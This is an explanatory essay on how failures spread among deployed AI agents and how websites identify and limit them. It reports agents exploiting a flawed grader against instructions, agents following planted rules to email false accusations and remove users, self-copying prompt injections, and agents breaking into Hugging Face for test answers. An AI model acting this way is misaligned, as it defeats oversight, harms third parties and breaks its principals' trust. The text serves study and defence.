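By then the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Among those computers r was close to 1, so having 500 of them made a hospital hardly safer than having one.

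*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning the hospitals' online services to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. The scans couldn't confirm the cause at each hospital, but one type of scan found 128 outages on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

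### Can one correction repair every copy?

A company that hosts a model can correct it for all its users at once. CrowdStrike also corrected its file centrally, but this protected only the computers that hadn't yet received the faulty version. Someone had to repair each crashed machine by hand. In the hospital study, 58% of services recovered within six hours, while about 8% took more than two days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July, ten days after the company withdrew the file.

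A hosted model should be easier to repair than a computer that won't start, but fixing it does not reverse the orders and cancellations that agents have already sent. A central update can also spread a fault as quickly as a fix, as CrowdStrike's did.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but these precautions didn't cover the settings files. After the outage, the company promised to send such files to a small group of computers first. If it had started with 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

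AI companies can release model updates in stages too. This works best for faults that appear immediately, such as crashes. If a new model misread only the refund rules for January sales, a staged release in October could reach every agent before anyone noticed the mistake.

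## Do mistakes spread from one agent to another?

Similar agents can make the same mistake without any contact. A mistake can also spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose an agent misreads a shop's refund policy and posts a wrong summary on a shopping forum. Other agents that read the forum may repeat the error, even if they run on different models and would have understood the policy had they read it directly.

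Epidemiologists measure spread with a number called R, which here is the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. One case leads to R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying S by R gives the same sum without its first term, so S − RS = 1. The expected total is 2 cases when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. Small reductions in R matter most when R is close to 1. For example, cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total.

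If R is above 1, each round has more new cases, on average, than the last. At R = 1.5, one case leads to an expected total of 171 after ten rounds. Growth continues until something limits it, such as human intervention or a shortage of unaffected agents. Ten rounds might take ten days if agents read one another's work daily, or ten minutes if they read it constantly.

Whether a mistake spreads also depends on chance. Suppose half of affected agents affect three others and half affect none, which again makes R = 1.5. The spread will still die out about 62% of the time, so one test in which nothing spreads is weak evidence that R is below 1.

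### Messages, files, web pages and memory

R depends on how many agents read what an affected agent writes and how many of those act on it. A message normally reaches only the agents it was sent to. A shared file reaches every agent that opens it, perhaps long after its author has finished. A web page can reach agents with unrelated owners, although the agents that swapped answers on DseWiki all came from OpenAI. Many agents also keep notes between tasks, so an agent can repeat a mistake weeks after everyone else has corrected it.

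Small errors can build up as information passes from one agent to another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article from the new text. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

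Losing only about 6% of the remaining correct answers in each rewrite would produce that decline, and someone who checked a single rewrite might well accept it. The exact figures are a poor guide to current agents because GPT-3.5 is an old model and a humorous version of an article may reasonably leave out some facts.

### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

In 2026 Google DeepMind saw cheating spread through a group of agents in an experiment on how they collaborate. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 71 maths problems, some of them unsolved. An automatic grader checked their proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library of every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect it.

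The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. Others found these proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34 problems.

Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule and exploited the flaw. Another five hesitated or refused at first but then cheated too. Twenty-four objected, and 62 never noticed.

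The five converts had seen other agents cheat without any penalty, and one reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Honesty also put them at a disadvantage, because an agent working on a real proof could lose all its work if another agent's false proof was accepted first. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that each problem locked permanently once a proof was accepted.

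The 24 objectors warned others privately and on the public board, and some boycotted the task. Several sent the organisers technical reports that proposed repairs, but nobody was reading the feedback channel during the run. The agents had no way to remove a false proof from the library, reopen a problem or block a cheat, so they could only try to persuade the others. Persuading most of them would not have been enough, because the 14 cheats needed an average of fewer than three problems each to finish the set.

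A person reading the complaints could have paused the run. A delay before new proofs entered the library would also have slowed the copying. The researchers argue that repairing graders isn't enough, because agents can find flaws faster than people can fix them. They want agents to be able to dispute results and impose gradually stronger penalties. They also defend open communication, because the same library and messages that spread the method let honest agents discover the fraud.

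The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But this was a case study of one model under one set of rules, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how many agents would cheat elsewhere. Giving agents the power to punish one another is also risky, because someone can trick them into punishing the innocent.

### Agents of Chaos

Mistakes spread from one agent to another in *Agents of Chaos*, a study published in February 2026. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual computer, email account and editable memory. The agents also used the chat service Discord to talk with people and one another. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail.

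One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat group. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added invented holidays with special rules and a list of banned members. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, sent emails without permission and removed people from the group, including some of the researchers. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked. This shows that the false rules could reach a second agent through a web page, a memory file and a message, but it doesn't show that the second agent would obey them.

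In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made up an emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and people began asking about it within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the forum for agents, but its account was suspended.

Spread can also form a loop. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. Each message produced exactly one more, so R was 1 and the conversation had no natural end. It lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers had designed this test after a false alarm. An owner had shut Flux down to stop an exchange that looked endless, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

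Agreement between agents can give false confidence. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the claim as a trick, but they had checked it by asking that same account. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same faulty check.

Caution also spread between agents. When a researcher asked two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to probe their computers, and the second agent decided to refuse such requests in future. In another test, an agent refused to publish a fake system notice designed to make other agents leak information and spread false claims.

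Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. A researcher could try several tricks and report the one that worked, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked independently even when told to. The study is good evidence that mistakes can pass between agents with this much access, but we can't use it to estimate R.

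### Prompt injections that copy themselves

A prompt injection can include an instruction to copy the injection into whatever the agent writes next. Each agent that obeys exposes other agents to it, so the injection can spread like a computer worm.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed in the laboratory that injected instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another. These injections did more damage than ordinary ones in most of their tests. Labelling messages from other agents, combined with existing defences, greatly reduced the success rate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes another 2024 experiment, in which a single doctored image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, spreading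 from one agent to a million takes 20 rounds.

Researchers have since found the same weakness in newer models and in a commercial product. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions could copy themselves from one document to the next through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had discovered self-copying injections that worked on some of the company's models.

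OpenAI had seen no sign of self-replicating prompt injections in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The company now trains new models to resist them. Outside commentators quoted in Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) think businesses should also restrict which agents can write files or send messages.

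One reason for the lack of real outbreaks may be that most people's email still has no agent reading it. Suppose an affected agent sends the injection in 200 emails before anyone notices. If 10% of the recipients have an agent that reads their email, and 2% of those agents obey the injection, then R, the average number of agents each affected agent goes on to affect, is 200 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.4. One case then leads to an average of about 1.7 cases in total, including the first. If 60% of recipients had such agents, R would be 2.4 and the injection could keep spreading, even though the agents would be no easier to fool. Developers would have to cut the share that obey from 2% to about 0.8% to bring R below 1.

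### What tests of single agents miss

A developer can measure the 2% by testing one agent, but can't tell from that test whether R is 0.4 or 2.4, because R also depends on how many other agents are reading. This is one reason Hammond and colleagues object that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation". They argue that an error rate that is acceptable in one agent may do serious harm in a network.

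Google DeepMind makes a similar argument in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), a call for research proposals published on 11 June. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and together they offer up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. The money is for realistic test environments, research into how networks of agents fail, stress tests of systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control large groups of agents. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

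Few developers publish tests of how agents behave in groups. In August, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two kinds in system cards, the safety documents that companies release with new models. These were some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in promoting this research, but there is independent evidence that groups can behave differently from their members.

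Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. Groups running on other Claude models were right only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts they shared influenced them more than the private facts that would have corrected them.

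More capable models may be better at spotting unreliable sources. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies by comparing the reports. When the lies were most frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the weakest models.

An agent's willingness to break rules can also change when it is around other agents. DeepMind's five converts might have passed an honesty test alone. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left one another messages in the names of shared files. OpenAI cleared this message board without realising what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. One agent reasoned that it should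 continue the attack because of "peers doing it".

Anderson cautions that it is hard to judge how much influence these messages had. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Anderson also cites a 2026 study that found it easy, for now, to prevent harmful ideas from spreading between agents, though realistic spread may be difficult to simulate.

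### Are laboratory groups too closely connected?

DeepMind's 100 agents ran on the same model, worked on the same problems and read the same library. Most agents on the web have different owners and tasks, and many may never read anything another agent has written. An agent shopping for running shoes, for example, would have little reason to use a false proof. Anthropic also expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments. These differences are a good reason not to assume that a mistake could spread across the web in 27 minutes.

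But some agents outside laboratories are closely connected. A company's agents may share files, instructions and a chat channel, and agents with different owners can meet on a public forum. A researcher once asked Ash to delete a secret, and Ash posted on Moltbook about deleting it. An agent from outside the laboratory misread the post and put Ash on a list of "arrests", falsely accusing it of stealing credentials.

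An average for the whole web can hide such groups. If R is 0.1 for 99% of agents and 2 for the 1% that work in closely connected offices, the average is about 0.12, which looks harmless. But a mistake that starts in one of those offices could affect most of the agents there. Companies that give their agents a shared library should therefore take DeepMind's result seriously, even if it is a poor guide to the web as a whole.

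## Can a website recognise an agent, and may it turn it away?

A shop owner who notices unusual traffic may want to know whether a visitor is a person or a program, who operates the program, and which customer it is acting for. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, the owner might learn that a visitor is an OpenAI agent without knowing whether its user is a regular customer or a ticket tout.

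### Names and CAPTCHAs

A browser or bot sends a line of text with each request that gives its name. The visitor's software writes this line, so a bot can claim to be Chrome or another company's agent. Some agents look like people without claiming anything false. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents use real browsers based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, so they send the same kind of name as human visitors. If an agent runs on its user's computer, its requests also come from an ordinary home internet address.

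CAPTCHAs don't reliably identify agents because the model behind an agent can solve many of them. Even a test that no program could pass would show only that a person was there at that moment, and that person could then let an agent take over the browser.

### Recognising agents by how they type and scroll

Wang and colleagues tested whether a website can recognise agents by their behaviour. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply on a forum. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in another 546 recorded sessions.

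The researchers recorded two kinds of fingerprint. A browser fingerprint combines details that a browser reveals about its computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. They trained a program on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as a person or one of the seven agents, then tested it on the rest. The table gives the program's F1 score, which is 1 if there are no missed cases or false alarms and falls with either.

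| Evidence | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

Browser fingerprints did worse because they mostly describe the computer, and three of the agents had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Behaviour differed much more. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and those that pressed keys typed much faster and more evenly than the students. The agents also tended to scroll in jumps.

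In a separate comparison, the researchers' program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. The comparison favoured the researchers' program, because they had trained it on the same agents and website.

The perfect score also rests on only about 109 human sessions, and finding no false alarms among so few is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, 2% of them from agents, and its detector catches every agent but also flags 2% of human visits. It would flag 2,000 agent visits and 1,960 human visits a day, so almost half of the flagged visits would come from people. Some of those people may use dictation software or a password manager, which, like agents, fill in text without normal typing. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people, so a detector would need regular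 retraining.

Behaviour can show that a visitor is automated and often which product it is. It can't show who the agent is working for.

### Impersonation in both directions

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software posing as a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit was a failed attempt to sign in. Pogorelec reports that the security firm Cequence attributes them to attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the real agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

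If a site had trusted the name, the attackers could have tried their passwords. Blocking the name would have stopped them only until they picked another, and it would also have turned away the real agent's users.

Cequence also found the opposite disguise at the telecom carrier, where the new automated visitors looked like ordinary desktop browsers. A browser update exposed them, because the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version, while the share of this automated traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% within 48 hours. One operator was probably updating a large group of browsers it ran in the cloud.

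Cequence advises companies to judge visitors by what they do and to save extra checks for risky steps, such as payments and changes to account control. Cequence benefits from this advice because it sells this kind of monitoring, but the marketplace case supports the advice, since a visitor that does nothing but fail to sign in is suspicious whatever name it gives.

### Signed requests

A digital signature would let a site check an agent's name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a system called Web Bot Auth. In the current draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), bots sign their requests and publish the information that websites need to check them. A typical visit works like this:

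1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a line called "Signature-Agent" that tells the site where to find the public key.
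4. The site's server fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The site applies whatever rules its owner has set for that operator.

The signature covers the site's name, so someone who copies a signed request can't use it at another shop. They might be able to resend it to the same shop before it expires, unless the shop keeps a record of signatures it has already accepted.

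A valid signature proves that the sender of a request had access to the operator's private key. If the consumer agent's operator had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the 414,210 fake visits immediately. But signatures would not have exposed the telecom carrier's visitors, because a program that passes as a person doesn't sign its requests.

An operator normally signs for all its customers, so a ticket tout who subscribes to a well-known agent gets the same signature as everyone else. Anyone who steals the private key can pose as the operator until the operator withdraws the matching public key and websites delete their saved copies.

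Signatures also favour large companies. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could publish a key, but a shop would have no reason to trust an unfamiliar name, since a spammer can publish a key too. If sites admit only the operators they know, new developers may have to win recognition from thousands of site owners, or from a few companies such as Cloudflare that protect many sites.

The IETF's working group adopted the first version of the standard on 1 September 2026, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026). Some bot-detection companies have started using the system before the standard is final.

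### Permission from the principal

A site can find out whom an agent is acting for by using a delegated credential, a digital permission that links the agent to its principal. Many websites already issue something similar, such as when a user lets a calendar app read their email account. The app sends the user to the email provider's sign-in page, where the user reviews and approves the requested access. The provider then gives the app a token, a code that the app includes with each later request. The app never receives the user's password, and the user can cancel the token without changing the password.

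An agent could use the same process. A gym might issue a token that lets an agent book and cancel one member's classes until the end of the month. If the gym's software had enforced such a limit, the agent in Australia could not have removed another customer from the waiting list. An agent that signs in with its user's password can usually do everything the user can, and the site's operator may not know that an agent is involved.

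Delegated credentials also make fairer rate limits possible. If a member has five agents, the gym can count all their requests towards one allowance and give the same allowance to a member who books by hand.

The credential shows that the account holder approved this agent for certain actions. Like AP2's payment mandates, it can't show that the agent understood its instructions or resisted a prompt injection. Many tokens work for anyone who has them, so an agent can pass one to a sub-agent and a thief can use a stolen copy. Developers can tie the token to a private key held by the agent, which makes a copied token useless without the key.

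People without an account can't get such a credential, and neither can customers of a site that doesn't offer one. The site also decides which agents are eligible, so a shop could refuse tokens to a rival's agent. If sites required credentials just to read public pages, readers would also have to give up their anonymity to use an agent.

### Proof that a person is involved

A personhood credential is meant to make fake accounts harder to open by showing that an account belongs to a human, without revealing who that is.

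On 23 June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would develop a related system, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge and submit it for standardisation, as Bernama's *Cloudflare Collaborates With Leading Browsers to Develop a Privacy-First Protocol* (2026) reports. The e-commerce company Shopify is also involved. According to TechSpot, a site with good reason to believe a user is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites to show that the visitor is a person or an agent acting for one.

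One way to make a token anonymous is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number it cannot see. Some versions of Privacy Pass, an existing system that PACT builds on, use this method. The example below uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing each product by 33.

Suppose the user's browser picks 17 as its token. To hide it from the issuer, the browser picks a second number, 2, and multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136. It divides 136 by 33 and sends the remainder, 4, to the issuer. The issuer raises 4 to its secret power, 7, divides the result by 33 and returns the remainder, 16. The browser divides 16 by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 8, which is a valid signature for 17. A shop can check the signature with the issuer's public power, 3, because 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33.

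The issuer has seen only 4 and 16, while the shop sees only 17 and 8. Even if they compare records, they can't link the token to the user. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret power.

Such a token proves that the issuer was willing to vouch for someone, but one person could use several tokens to open several accounts. To prevent this, an issuer could give each person a single credential that always produces the same pseudonym on a given site but different ones on different sites. A forum could then detect a second registration but couldn't track the person across other sites.

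People could still rent out their credentials. If each rental cost $5, a seller would pay $100 for the 20 fake reviews that lifted the rating of a product with 40 reviews in the earlier example. The same attack on a product with 4,000 reviews would cost $10,000, so personhood credentials would help most where attackers already need many fake accounts. Malicious software could also steal tokens from a user's computer.

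Anonymous tokens would exclude people who can't satisfy an issuer, perhaps because they have no identity document or avoid the large platforms that know their users well. But current defences exclude people too. Mozilla's *PACT* describes the registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs that visitors meet when they use a private window or a VPN (a service that hides their internet address). A token could spare these visitors some of this, if sites don't start demanding one from everybody.

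PACT isn't available yet. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* describes it as a design proposal. Privacy Pass, however, is already in use and has helped users of the anonymity browser Tor avoid constant CAPTCHAs.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Whether a site may refuse an agent is a separate question from whether it can recognise one. The main American case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop in the user's Amazon account.

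Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past it, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In October a lawyer for Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's shop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law.

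On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge held that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order.

The appeals court's reasoning depends on how Comet works, which the law firm Cooley describes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The federal law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court defined access as entering the system. It concluded that the user enters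 Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity therefore probably hadn't broken the law.

The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer.

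The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws and was a preliminary judgment on the evidence so far. The court left open claims based on contracts or other kinds of harm. It also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer's servers communicate directly with the website.

That last exception could matter a great deal, because two of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, run on remote computers rather than the user's own. If a customer gave Comet and ChatGPT Agent the same shopping task, a court following this reasoning could decide that the developer accessed the shop in one case and the customer in the other, even though the shop would gain or lose about the same in both.

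Amazon asked the court to reconsider. In its petition, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon changed its approach that month, and now relies mainly on its contract with customers in its disputes with both Meta and Perplexity. On the evening of 20 September, it started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

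The August ruling did not require Amazon to let agents in, and a footnote expressly preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. An American website can therefore block an agent it recognises, but it may not be able to use anti-hacking law against the developer of an agent that gets past the block.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, suggests in comments on McCarthy's post that Amazon might have a stronger claim against its own customers, who have accepted its terms. He worries that people could face serious legal liability if they don't check every site's rules before sending an agent there, but he also sees why the law might support an owner who has clearly refused agents.

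### Why site owners want to refuse agents

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that its agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because a secure store supplies them without showing them to Muse. Both statements could be true, since a system can store a password without letting the model read it. The gym booking and the deleted databases show that Amazon's general concern about agents is reasonable, but they aren't evidence against Muse or Comet.

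Site owners also object to the cost of serving agents. In the United States, they can sometimes sue for trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's property. Pattison and colleagues recount that eBay used it in 2000 to stop a crawler that generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. In a later case, *Intel v. Hamidi*, the court limited the rule by rejecting a claim against a defendant who had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers.

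This rule works better against a single large crawler than against many separate agents. If 10,000 people's agents together made up 1.5% of a site's traffic, each person's share would average 0.00015%. The site's owner would bear the same burden as eBay but would struggle to show that any one user had caused noticeable harm.

It is harder to say whether agents do harm by skipping advertisements, because this may save their users time and money while removing income that helps pay for the site. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity complained about "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" its customers with. Amazon says agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop and so show customers products without regard to their shopping history.

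Amazon also has a competitive interest in blocking outside agents, because a shop that can exclude them all can steer customers towards its own agent. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's choice whether to take part. The comparison is strongest if Meta presents Amazon's products as part of its own service. It is weaker if Muse only places an order that the customer could have placed in the same account, since few restaurants would object to a customer sending a friend to collect dinner.

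### The case for sending software in your place

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for access. Delegation means that people who may use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent they have authorised. Transparency means that agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Proportional restriction means that a platform may limit agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means available.

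Agents could help most where people find it hard to leave a service. Online platforms are often called walled gardens because their owners control what enters and leaves. Pattison and colleagues cite Marro and Torr (2025) for the idea that agents can connect such services from the user's side, without the owners' cooperation. For example, an agent could copy someone's contacts and photographs from one social network to another that has no import button. It could also compare prices, challenge unfair charges or cancel subscriptions for people who can't afford a human assistant. Pattison's co-author Matthew Boulos works for the AI company Imbue, so the group isn't entirely disinterested.

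The argument for delegation is persuasive when an agent does roughly what its principal would have done, and less so when it does far more. A gym member may check for a free place, but the gym never expected 50 members to check every minute. Members' patience had always set an unwritten limit on that right. A fair rule would therefore let the agent in but hold its principal to one allowance, however many agents they use. The gym could enforce this rule with delegated credentials, and it would be less restrictive than a ban.

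Lost advertising revenue is harder to fit into the three principles. If it counts as a concrete harm, almost any commercial website could justify excluding agents, but if it doesn't, some free sites may have to charge or close. A fee for agents, like the per-page charges some publishers are trying, might be a reasonable compromise for sites that depend on advertising, but it is harder to justify for a shop that already earns money from each sale.

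Operators also need a reason to make their agents identify themselves. Amazon wants agents to do so but also wants to decide whether to admit them, so an honest agent may be blocked while a disguised one gets through. Site owners could change this by giving identified agents better access, as Wikimedia already does with its rate limits.

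## What would keep the damage small, and who would pay for it?

A website that can identify the person an agent works for can hold that person to a limit. Which limit helps depends on what causes the harm. For example, a spending cap would not have saved the databases that agents deleted, and a backup doesn't reduce spam.

### Limits on volume, spending and timing

Rate limits reduce harm that comes from volume, such as scraping, spam and constant checking of booking pages. A limit per principal works better than one per account, because nobody can get around it by opening more accounts. But it might not have stopped the 40 emails that iLands agents sent to the professor Jeff Sebo, because the agents may have had 40 different owners. A limit on how many iLands agents can write to the same recipient would have worked better.

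A spending cap limits what a fault can cost the agent's owner. Software has to check the cap before each payment, because cloud bills can arrive a day late. The cap doesn't protect other people, such as the customer an agent removed from a gym's waiting list.

Staggered timing reduces the load on websites and gives people a chance to catch a shared mistake. Suppose a million agents have to file the same form, and a model update makes them all fill it in wrongly. If they all file at 9 a.m., the office receives a million wrong forms. If they file at random times over ten hours and the model's developer stops them after 15 minutes, the office receives about 25,000.

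Automatic halts stop a fault sooner, but only when software can detect that something is wrong. A travel agency could pause its agent after 20 cancellations in a minute, before it writes to another 480 hotels. The same rule would cause delays when an airport closes and the agency needs to cancel 500 bookings.

### A $50 cap and a one-hour delay

Suppose an agent buys household supplies, usually about $20 worth a day. Its owner caps its spending at $50 a day and delays every payment by an hour, during which the owner can cancel it. These limits are usually a minor inconvenience, since the supplies may arrive slightly later and the owner has to approve the occasional order above $50. The delay would be a bigger nuisance if the agent were buying concert tickets that sell out in minutes.

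A fault makes the agent order the same $5 pack of batteries every minute, starting at 9 a.m. The table shows how much money is gone by the time the owner notices and cancels any pending orders.

| Limits | Owner notices after 40 minutes | Owner notices after 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 | $3,600 |
| One-hour delay only | $0 | $3,300 |
| $50 cap only | $50 | $50 |
| Both | $0 | $50 |

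The delay prevents any loss if the owner looks within the hour, but hardly helps if nobody looks until the evening. The cap works whether or not anyone is watching, but it resets every day, so an owner away for a week would lose $350. The cap also has to count pending payments. Otherwise, the agent could line up $300 of orders before the first one counted towards it.

If a million agents have the same fault, the cap alone lets them spend $50 million in the first ten minutes. The delay is much more useful here than for a single agent. Even if only one owner in 1,000 checks within half an hour, about 1,000 people will discover the problem, and the company that runs the agents will have another half hour to cancel everyone's payments. This assumes the company reads complaints promptly and can cancel payments for all its users.

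### Approval, expiry and undo

Asking a person to approve each irreversible act protects against misunderstandings, provided that the person reads the request. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares agents that ask too often to attackers who send someone sign-in requests until the person approves one without thinking. If a user carefully reads only five requests a day and the agent sends 50, a dangerous request has about a 10% chance of being read carefully. If the agent asks only before deleting, paying or contacting strangers, the user may be able to read every request. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve a series of actions in advance.

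Expiry dates deal with agents their owners have forgotten. Someone who sets an agent to watch flight prices for a summer holiday may never switch it off. The agent's permission to use an account is the easiest thing to put an expiry date on. NIST recommends short-lived credentials mainly because a thief can keep using a long-lived one. Short-lived credentials also end a forgotten agent's access, even if the program is still running.

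Being able to undo an action reduces permanent harm. Software can save old versions of files, but undoing other people's losses takes more thought. The gym could have told the removed customer at once and kept their place for an hour, which would have given a say to the one person who had not agreed to anything.

### Charging senders in computing time

Limits set by an agent's owner do not help much when the owner is willing to bother strangers. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. The puzzle would depend on the message, the recipient and the time, so that nobody could reuse a solution. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly and discard any message without one. With a ten-second puzzle, one computer could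 send at most 8,640 emails a day, which is far more than most people need but too few for a spammer. They also allowed for a secret shortcut that a trusted authority could use to let approved bulk mail through.

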